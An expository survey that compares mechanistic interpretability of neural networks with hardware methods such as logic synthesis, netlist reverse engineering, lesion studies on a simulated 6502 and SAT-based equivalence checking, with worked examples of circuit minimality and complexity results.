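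*Cirbo* (Averkov, Belova et al., 2025) describes a program that can build a circuit from a truth table or shrink an existing one. To shrink a circuit, it selects a few neighbouring gates, determines what they compute, and uses a SAT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) to look for a smaller replacement. The usual circuit for adding five bits uses two full adders and a half adder, or 12 gates if XOR counts as one gate. The program reduced this to 11. It can also sometimes use fewer gates when certain inputs never occur. For example, the sum of six bits is never 7, so a stage that reads this sum may output anything for 7. An interpretability circuit can be smaller for the same reason if it only has to work on one task's prompts.

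In a 2024 contest to find small circuits for 100 functions, the program's circuits were on average 12% smaller than the best from the year before, and one that computes the remainder after a division shrank from 1,158 gates to 190. Proving that no smaller circuit exists is much harder. Averkov and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a given function of ten bits has no circuit with 40 gates.

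Parity is one of the few functions for which theorists know the exact minimum circuit size. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, explain that computing the parity of n bits takes 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates if NOT gates aren't counted. They show that every smallest circuit is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each of which computes the XOR of two bits or its negation. The tree can have any shape. For four bits, the blocks can form a chain, or two blocks can each combine a pair of bits and a third can combine the results. Both circuits use nine gates, so a function can have more than one smallest circuit.

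### Four kinds of minimality

Within interpretability, "minimal" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four, using a toy network with two input bits and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six. Equal components cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing a component sets its value to 0, and a circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 are faithful:

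| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

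Each condition implies the ones above it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one component changes the output, but it is not subset-minimal because removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves the output unchanged. The pair {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because it contains no smaller faithful circuit, but it is not the smallest faithful circuit because {v₁} is also faithful and has only one component.

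The paper presents {v₁, …, v₅} as a circuit that meets only the weakest condition, but it is also locally minimal by the paper's definition, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full network is a better example, because removing v₁ changes the output but removing v₆ does not.

### When pruning stops too early

Many automatic methods find circuits by greedy pruning. They start with the whole network, try removing each component in turn, and leave it out if the rest is still faithful. On the toy network, greedy pruning removes only v₆, whatever order it tries the components in, so it ends with a circuit of five components even though one component is enough for a faithful circuit.

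Pruning stops at five components because the faithfulness test is not monotonic. A test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Here {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not, because nothing in the circuit cancels v₂. To get from five components to one, pruning would have to pass through unfaithful circuits or remove two components at once.

The same thing happens with ReLU units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example

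f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the function, so greedy pruning keeps them all, even though the last term is enough.

Language models also have parts that work against each other. Wang and colleagues' simpler indirect-object circuit, for example, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their full circuit. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller circuit would pass.

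If the test is monotonic, greedy pruning always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended at C, and C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Take a component that is in C but not in C′. Pruning kept it because removing it would have made the circuit at that stage unfaithful. But the circuit without that component would still have contained all of C′, so a monotonic test would have passed it.

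The pruned circuit may still not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour works whenever component a is present, or b and c together. If pruning starts with a, it removes a and must then keep both b and c. One way to find the smallest circuit is to list the sets whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour: {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. With a monotonic test, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one member of every such set, so the smallest circuit here is {a}. Finding the smallest circuit this way is NP-hard in general, although solvers often succeed in practice, and even an incomplete list gives a lower bound on its size.

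Researchers can make the test monotonic by making it stricter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires a circuit to match the network for every input in a region and every combination of values that the removed components could take. A component added to the circuit takes its true value, which was already one of the values tested, so the larger circuit has to pass fewer tests. This argument works only if any mix of values from different inputs counts as a possible combination.

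That condition can change which circuits are faithful. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal in normal use. If the test includes mixes in which they differ, {v₁} fails because v₂ and v₃ no longer cancel. The only faithful circuits are then {v₁, …, v₅} and the full network. Greedy pruning now finds the smallest circuit, but that circuit has five components instead of one.

Stronger kinds of minimality also take more work. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, one greedy pass needs 144 faithfulness tests. Repeating the pass until no more heads can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may need up to 10,440 tests. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only about eight tests with a binary search, which removes the first half of the heads, then removes more if the rest is faithful or fewer if it is not. The search finds a head whose removal breaks the circuit, but gives little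 information about the other remaining heads.

### How hard is circuit discovery?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of such searches grows with the size of a multi-layer perceptron. They considered local queries, about behaviour on given inputs, and global queries, about behaviour on every possible input. Most of these queries are NP-hard, including the search for a faithful circuit with at most a given number of neurons.

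Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even for a single input. Any map of towns joined by roads can be turned into a network with one input, a neuron for each town that copies the input, a neuron for each road that fires if either of its two towns' neurons fires, and an output neuron that fires only if every road neuron does. On the input 1, the network outputs 1. A faithful circuit needs all the road neurons and, for each road, the neuron of at least one of its two towns. Finding the smallest circuit therefore means choosing the fewest towns that include at least one end of every road, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The network has only three layers of neurons and all its weights are 1, so the problem can be hard for shallow networks with simple weights too.

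| Query | On given inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that transfers a behaviour when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal faithful circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
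| Find a subset-minimal faithful circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and theorists believe it is strictly larger. The extra difficulty comes from having to find one circuit that works for every input, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching over all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere.

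They also show that finding a small faithful circuit stays hard even when the network's depth, its weights and the size of the circuit are all small. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. These results rely on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. A small search space does make it easier to check whether a behaviour on a given input survives the removal of neurons from a given group. One can try every subset of the group, which is feasible for ten neurons but not for a hundred.

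Because the local queries are NP-complete, a program can efficiently translate them into logical formulas and give them to a SAT solver. SAT is hard in general, but solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice. The global search for a small circuit has no such efficient translation unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the behaviour of ACDC, a popular automatic method that goes through components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the output. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can contain many unnecessary parts, as the "greater than" circuit did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

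Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method finds the smallest circuit in every network, but trained networks might be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence seems weak, because a poor method can leave unnecessary parts in a circuit even when the smallest one is easy to find. For example, greedy pruning keeps five components in the toy network, where the smallest circuit is obvious. Logic synthesis also shows that a circuit can be useful without a guarantee that it is the smallest. The contest entries were useful before anyone reduced them further, and most are probably still not the smallest.

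Complexity theorists know less about their own version of the search, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which is to find the size of the smallest circuit that computes a given truth table. For a function of n inputs, the table has 2^n rows. A proposed circuit can be checked on every row in time polynomial in the table's length, so the problem is in NP. Carmosino and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after nearly fifty years, nobody had shown whether it is NP-hard. Several variants are known to be NP-hard, including those for functions with several outputs and for circuits that are an OR of ANDs.

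One promising strategy was to extend a hardness proof for partly specified truth tables. That proof relies on a good understanding of the smallest circuits for OR. Carmosino and colleagues tried replacing OR with XOR, but found that XOR's smallest circuits are also too regular for the extension to work.

There is also evidence that some versions are not NP-hard. If the size limit is far below the length of the truth table, very few truth tables have circuits that small. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) points out that such a sparse problem cannot be NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses to one of its lower levels. Most theorists expect no such collapse.

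Of the two searches, only the one within a network is known to be hard, even though it has fewer parts to choose from. A network's wiring can encode another problem directly, as with the map of towns, but it is much less clear how to do this with a truth table. Adolfi and colleagues consider existing work on truth tables too general to apply to interpretability.

### Eighty-five circuits for one XOR network

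Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a program to try every circuit. They ran each circuit with all other nodes and edges removed, and counted it as perfect if it gave the right answer on all the validation data, which were bits with added noise. They found 85 perfect circuits.

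They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing which of its activations mean 0 and which mean 1. The labels have to be consistent, meaning that running the network and then reading off the labels gives the same result as computing with the gates. For example, in the counting network for XOR, the first hidden unit outputs 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The second hidden unit is an AND gate. If both were AND gates, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same hidden-unit labels but different outputs, so the first unit can only be labeled OR.

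In the trained network, consistency excluded far fewer possibilities. Each perfect circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two Boolean formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry their intermediate values. They used a stricter test, which replaces those neurons' activations with those from another input and checks that the output changes as the formula predicts. Both formulas passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network perfectly.

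Some of this variety may be less serious than it looks. A perfect circuit does not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary edges. With only two input bits, many different gates can also fit the same few activations. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

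Exhaustive searches like these are impossible in language models, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, which were common in some extractions and rare in others. Edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating an extraction with the same kind of token also gave different edges.

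Different subgraphs may therefore be different samples of one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed small differences, differences between token positions, or differences between features inside a component.

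Other results suggest that this doesn't always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

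### A unique diagram for every function

Decision diagrams can give every Boolean function a unique representation. A decision diagram tests the input bits one at a time and follows a branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches the output. It is ordered if every path tests the bits in the same order, and reduced if no two nodes are identical and no node's two branches lead to the same place. In 1986, Randal Bryant proved that, once the order is fixed, every function has exactly one reduced ordered diagram.

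For the XOR of a and b, with a tested first, the diagram has one node that tests a and two that test b, with the branches of one swapped relative to the other. Both logic formulas for XOR lead to this diagram, and so do both ReLU networks when their inputs are bits. A program can therefore check whether two circuits are equivalent by building and comparing their diagrams.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 when at least one of 20 pairs of bits is (1, 1). Its diagram needs 40 nodes if it tests the two bits of each pair one after the other, but 2,097,150 if it tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits, because each combination of first bits must then lead to a different node. For some functions, including the middle bit of a product, every order gives an exponentially large diagram.

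A diagram of this kind is unique because it depends only on the function, not on its implementation. All 85 circuits compute XOR on bits, so they all have the same three-node diagram, and it can't be used to tell which one is right.

### Do we need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that having several valid explanations is not a defect. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps to predict or control the system. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two use different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

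The comparison works better for some circuits than others. Two circuits that share a core and differ only in a few interchangeable edges may be equally good for most purposes. But {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} in the toy network suggest different experiments. Someone who takes {v₁} as the full explanation would wrongly expect the network to keep working without v₂, and someone who prefers {v₂, v₄} would wrongly expect it to keep working without v₁. Each circuit can produce the right output alone, but neither fully explains how the network produces it.

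Whether alternative circuits matter also depends on what the circuit is used for. If component a alone can produce a behaviour, and b and c together can too, a researcher who has found only {b, c} can still predict the output correctly. But deleting b and c will not remove the behaviour, because a can still produce it. Removing it reliably requires deleting a set of components that includes at least one from every faithful circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small set of this kind is NP-hard.

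## Reverse engineering chips and networks

Chip analysts sometimes have a complete circuit but no record of what it does. They may want to check it for malicious additions, look for security flaws or identify a counterfeit. Interpretability researchers often call their work reverse engineering, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Reverse engineering a netlist may be a closer comparison, because a netlist, like a neural network, is a graph of small operations without labels.

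### From gates to a purpose

The analyst starts with gates, registers and wires. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) assumes no knowledge of how the designers divided the chip into modules, what they named the signals or which settings they gave the synthesis software. In their review of 187 papers, Karadağ and colleagues divide the work from there into four steps:

| Step | Starts from | Produces | Automation |
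|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Unlabelled gates and wires | Groups of gates | Many algorithms, often with hand-set thresholds |
| Module identification | Groups of gates | Named modules, such as adders, with their inputs and outputs in order | Many algorithms, and solvers that confirm a guess |
| Algorithmic recovery | Modules and control logic | A description of what the circuit does over time | Partial; few papers combine control and data |
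| Sense-making | The recovered algorithm and its context | The purpose of the design | None; experts do it by hand |

Analysts can partition a chip into modules by looking at how its gates are connected and placed, since gates within a module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip and often sit close together. On a smaller scale, analysts look for the bits that make up one number. The eight register bits of a byte usually share a signal that controls when they load a new value, and similar gates feed each of them. A register bit whose input gates look unlike the others is more likely to belong to the control logic, which determines what the chip does next.

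A program can identify a module by comparing its wiring or its input–output behaviour with a library of known designs. Comparing behaviour works even if synthesis has rearranged the gates. The analyst still has to find out which wire carries which bit. In an 8-bit adder, flipping the lowest bit of one input can change all eight sum bits and the final carry, while flipping the highest bit can change only the highest sum bit and the carry. Setting one input wire to 1 and the rest to 0 turns on exactly one sum bit, which gives that wire's place value. Once the wires are in order, a solver can prove that the module adds correctly.

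Algorithmic recovery deals with behaviour over time. Control logic is often a finite state machine, in which a register holds the current state and gates compute the next one. Ten bits of state allow at most 1,024 states, so a program can try them all, but larger machines need a SAT solver or a similar tool. Combining the recovered state machine with the data modules is harder. Karadağ and colleagues describe a case study in which analysts traced a simulation by hand on real inputs. The analysts also used an automatic simulation, with symbols in place of some values, to generate a Python program that behaves like the circuit.

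People remain involved throughout hardware reverse engineering. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) found that every participant went through the same three phases of netlist analysis and switched between writing scripts and inspecting gates by hand.

### How well netlist analysis works

Nobody has automated the whole process. Many algorithms can't be used in sequence, because one needs perfect output from the step before or assumes a different type of chip. Almost all assume an error-free netlist, but recovering one from photographs normally introduces errors. Some researchers test only on netlists in which the synthesis software has not merged logic across modules, or only on purely arithmetic ones. *REVERSIM* (2023) notes that automated methods often work best on netlists synthesised from well-understood designs.

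A common method for finding a chip's state machine looks for a small group of registers that feed back into each other, because each state depends on the one before. This method can fail because a register that holds a running total also depends on its own previous value, and in real designs the feedback paths often join control and data registers into one large group.

Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results. They found 30 public sets of code or data and reproduced the key results of seven of the 187 papers (4%). The other 96% are not necessarily wrong, since only 18 papers had available materials, working tools and testable results, and most of the 11 failures among them came from missing netlists, datasets or scoring tools. The field has no widely shared benchmark, so it is hard to tell which method would work best on an unfamiliar chip.

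### What each analyst starts with

A chip analyst usually knows the parts in advance. The gates come from a limited library, every wire carries a bit, and a clock separates one step from the next. People designed the modules, so experience with adders on one chip helps in analyzing the next. This knowledge can also fill gaps in the data. The team that photographed the 6502 processor could not capture one layer of the chip, but inferred 1,018 transistors of a second type from the rest of the circuit.

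A chip's netlist is much harder to get than a network's weights. Analysts remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each one. Most published work covers manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. An interpretability researcher with access to the weights has an exact copy of the network and can run it on any input and change any activation.

Unlike someone reverse engineering a chip, a researcher studying a neural network has no agreed list of components and no designer's intentions to recover. Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that an explanation may reflect a story the analyst imposed instead of the model's computation. The cues for dividing a chip into modules are also less useful for networks. Neurons have no meaningful physical positions, and every component in an ordinary transformer can use the outputs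 of all earlier ones, so the wiring alone does not reveal separate modules.

Circuits already found in other networks may partly substitute for the library of known designs. If different networks learn similar circuits, as the universality hypothesis holds, researchers could look for the circuits they already know in a new model. The models that learned to track permutations offer some support for the hypothesis, since most learned one of two algorithms, but which one they learned could depend on the order of the training data.

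### Lesions in a simulated processor

Jonas and Kording tested how far an analyst can get without any knowledge of chip design. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had proposed a similar thought experiment in 2002, asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling (*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, 2014), an engineer would trace the components and draw a diagram, while a biologist would collect a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and see what happened.

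Jonas and Kording did this in simulation with three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They ran the first ten seconds of each without a player. (A fourth game, Asteroids, did not reliably produce images.) To damage a transistor, they forced it to stay on. A game counted as failed if the processor never drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
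| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the netlist.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 transistors are specialised because disabling them stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs that other programs may also need, and which ones seem specialised depends on which games the experimenters chose. The rules of Pitfall are in a program that the processor reads from memory, not in the processor itself.

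The 1,565 transistors with no effect may still be useful. Some may be needed only for instructions that the games do not use during startup, and others may already be on whenever their state matters, so forcing them on changes nothing.

Observing the intact processor was not much more informative. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the most recent pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. One method summarised all the activity as a combination of six patterns. Some of these followed the clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them does not explain how the processor carries out an instruction. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers that electrical engineering students learn. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the processor contained adders, they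 could have searched for them, as netlist analysts do.

### Which lessons apply to ablation

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation as the counterpart of a lesion study. It represents an ablation experiment with three variables: the input, the output and a binary variable that records whether the ablated components are intact. Because the binary variable doesn't capture what the components compute, an ablation can show that an attention head matters for a task without revealing its role. The same is true of lesioning a transistor.

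The lesson about specialisation applies less directly to neural networks. A network's weights contain both what it has learned and the mechanisms that use it, so a neuron could be specific to one task, although no 6502 transistor could be specific to Pitfall. Showing that a neuron is specific to a task still requires tests on other tasks, since even the components of the quote-closing circuit have many connections that the circuit does not use.

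Interpretability researchers can also run better experiments than the one on the 6502. Jonas and Kording wanted to make the processor repeat a single operation, so that damage would be easier to interpret. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by using pairs of prompts that differ in one name. Activation patching between such prompts can show what information a component carries, and researchers can measure gradual changes in the output instead of complete failure. Choosing good tasks matters as much as intervening precisely. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* argues that interventions test causes, but that understanding comes from studying behaviour.

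Lesions of larger regions can be informative. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites evidence from people with brain damage that language is separate from navigation, reasoning and mathematics. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might separate functions in the same way, but they consider locating a function only a first step towards understanding it.

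When applied to networks, sparse autoencoders raise the same problem as the method that found six patterns. A feature that closely follows some property of the text may be a by-product of the computation, so researchers need to test whether changing the feature has the expected effect.

### Removing parts in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the microprocessor study by removing several components at once. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

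The most damaging single removal was a connection from neuron 0 to itself. Yet removing neuron 0, along with that connection and ten others, did no harm. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. If only the inhibitory connection is removed, neuron 0 overrides the other outputs and the player freezes. Removing the input connection as well restores normal play, because there is no longer any excitation to inhibit.

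We can simplify this by scoring normal play as 1 and freezing as 0:

| Exciting input | Self-inhibition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Present | 1 |

Removing the input from the intact network changes nothing, so a single lesion doesn't reveal the input's effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each component's effect over all possible orders of adding the components. The input lowers the score by 1 if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second, so its value is −½. Self-inhibition has no effect if it is added first and raises the score by 1 if it is added second, so its value is +½. The input's negative value shows that it is harmful in some combinations.

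A Shapley value measures how much a component contributes, but Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that it does not show what the component computes. They explained the freezing by following the activity of the neurons involved. An exact calculation would also require testing all 2^N combinations of N components, so they sampled 1,000 orderings of the components instead. Doing the same for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would take about 143,000 tests, each on a set of prompts.

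Single lesions can mislead in GPT-2 small too, because its backup heads hide the effect of removing its name mover heads.

### Networks compiled from programs

Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists try their methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible for transformers with a compiler that turns short programs into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that work on each position separately into MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

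One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the input "xacx", the compiled model works in two steps:

1. An MLP marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. This model's stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each step's result. Researchers therefore know what every part does and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. They still have to specify the ablation method, because the correct set of edges depends on it. Miller and colleagues found this with a compiled model for the same task.

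Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, in which features often share directions. To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compressed version of the residual stream, kept the other weights fixed and penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. The x-counting model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14.

A model that sorts numbers also remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its internal values changed. The average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original model used a separate direction for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the compressed model. Lindner and colleagues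 regard tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for interpretability methods.

*InterpBench* (2024) pursues realism differently, by training new transformers whose heads and MLPs have to play the same roles as those in a compiled model. The benchmark contains 85 of these, plus a six-layer transformer trained to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The known answers concern whole heads and MLPs, so they are less useful for testing methods that work with individual neurons or features.

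Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, automated the reverse step, from weights to program. They compiled a large set of programs and trained a model to recover each one from the compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the originals. However, they trained it on weights in the compiler's simple format, which ordinary training does not produce.

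## How equivalence checking works in hardware

Unlike someone reverse engineering a chip, its designers have a reference design to compare the netlist with. Synthesis software rewrites a design many times while converting it to gates, and engineers may patch the netlist by hand when they find a bug late in a project. After each change, they need to check whether the new netlist computes the same function as the reference design.

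Equivalence checking uses logic either to prove that two circuits agree on every allowed input or to find an input on which they differ. Simulation can't prove this for most designs because there are too many inputs to try. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

### From two circuits to one formula

The standard first step in equivalence checking is to join the two circuits into a third, called a miter (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*). Both circuits receive the same inputs, an XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and an OR gate combines the results. The miter outputs 1 exactly when some pair of outputs differs, so the two circuits are equivalent if and only if the miter outputs 0 for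 every input.

We can check two formulas for XOR this way:

f = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

g = (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

The miter's output is m = f XOR g, and a SAT solver can search for values of a and b that make it 1. Most solvers need the problem as a list of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables and negated variables. A solution has to satisfy every clause at once. Tseitin's method gives each gate's output a variable of its own, then adds clauses that force the variable to take the correct value. With ¬ for NOT and ∨ for OR, the clauses are:

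| Variable | Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| p | a OR b | (¬a ∨ p), (¬b ∨ p), (a ∨ b ∨ ¬p) |
| q | a AND b | (a ∨ ¬q), (b ∨ ¬q), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ q) |
| f | p AND NOT q | (p ∨ ¬f), (¬q ∨ ¬f), (¬p ∨ q ∨ f) |
| r | a AND NOT b | (a ∨ ¬r), (¬b ∨ ¬r), (¬a ∨ b ∨ r) |
| s | NOT a AND b | (¬a ∨ ¬s), (b ∨ ¬s), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ s) |
| g | r OR s | (¬r ∨ g), (¬s ∨ g), (r ∨ s ∨ ¬g) |
| m | f XOR g | (f ∨ g ∨ ¬m), (¬f ∨ ¬g ∨ ¬m), (¬f ∨ g ∨ m), (f ∨ ¬g ∨ m) |

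In the row for p, the first two clauses make p equal 1 if either input is 1, and the third makes it 0 if both are 0. A final clause, m, requires the outputs to differ. The full formula has 23 clauses in nine variables. The number of clauses grows only in proportion to the number of gates.

No assignment satisfies all 23 clauses. Because m is 1, exactly one of f and g must be 1, which leaves two cases:

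- If f = 1 and g = 0, then p = 1 and q, r and s are all 0. If a is 1, r = 0 forces b to be 1, but then q would have to be 1. If a is 0, p = 1 forces b to be 1, but then s would have to be 1.
- If f = 0 and g = 1, then r or s is 1, so exactly one of a and b is 1. This makes p = 1 and q = 0, but then f would have to be 1.

Both cases end in contradictions, so the two circuits are equivalent. A solver works in much the same way. It guesses a value, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also adds a clause that records the cause of the contradiction, so that it does not try the same failing combination of values again. The branch with a = 1, for example, gives (¬a ∨ ¬f ∨ g), meaning that if a and f are both 1, so is g.

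Suppose a faulty edit replaces the second circuit with a OR b. The case f = 1 and g = 0 is still impossible, because f = 1 requires p = 1 and g now equals p. But f = 0 and g = 1 is possible. With p = 1, f can be 0 only if q is 1, which requires a = b = 1. The solver returns this assignment as a counterexample. An engineer can feed it to both circuits, see that they output 0 and 1, and trace the difference back to the faulty gate.

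SMT solvers can treat a number as a single value instead of as separate bits. *Logical Equivalence Checking*, from the documentation of the open-source hardware compiler CIRCT, gives the example of comparing x·2 with x + x for 32-bit numbers. The solver looks for an x that makes them different and finds none. A solver can also return "unknown", which neither proves the circuits equivalent nor provides a counterexample.

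### Why large designs can be easy to check

Equivalence checking is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it could decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, by comparing the formula's circuit with one that always outputs 0, so P would equal NP.

The circuits that engineers compare are much easier than the worst case, because one usually comes from the other. Synthesis changes many gates but leaves many internal signals that compute the same function as some signal in the original. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) explains that finding these signals makes it much easier to prove the whole circuits equivalent. The usual way to find and use them is SAT sweeping:

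1. Simulate both circuits on random inputs and group together the signals that always have the same value.
2. Starting near the inputs, ask a SAT solver to prove that two signals in a group are equal on every input.
3. If the proof succeeds, merge the two signals into one. If it fails, simulate the counterexample, which may also separate other signals that only looked equal.

Simulation groups the signals so that the solver doesn't have to compare every pair. *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) notes that only signals in the same group need a proof. Sweeping can also match a signal with the negation of another.

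For example, suppose two netlists compute the parity of 100 bits with a chain of 99 XORs. One builds each XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates, and the other builds it from four NAND gates. The first XOR in each chain has the same two input bits, so checking four cases proves the two outputs equal. The checker then merges these outputs into one signal. The second XOR in each chain now takes this signal and the third bit as inputs, which again gives four cases. Repeating this for all 99 XORs takes 396 cases, instead of the 2^100 needed to try every input.

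Merging also helps when the signals are only similar in structure. Chen and colleagues found that over half of the candidate pairs in their test circuits had the same structure as a pair already proved, so their program could merge the signals in each of those pairs without another proof.

Before about 2000, most checkers built a decision diagram for each of the two circuits and compared the diagrams. Chen and colleagues explain that this works well for small circuits but needs too much memory for large arithmetic ones, so SAT solvers gradually replaced decision diagrams.

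### Why multipliers are hard

Sweeping depends on finding internal signals that match. If the second parity chain reads the 100 bits in a scrambled order, the final outputs still agree, but few of the internal signals do. The solver then has to reason about many XORs at once. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that clause-learning solvers can need exponentially long proofs for such problems. Ordinary methods for solving linear equations, however, handle them quickly.

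Multipliers pose the same difficulty. Two designs may start with the same AND gates but add the results differently. An array multiplier adds one row at a time, whereas a Wallace tree adds many rows in parallel. Their partial sums rarely match, and their adders contain many XORs. *qSAT* (Kole, Djeridane et al., 2024) used Z3, a popular SMT solver, to check whether two such multipliers were equivalent, and found that the check took far longer for 12-bit numbers than for 11-bit ones.

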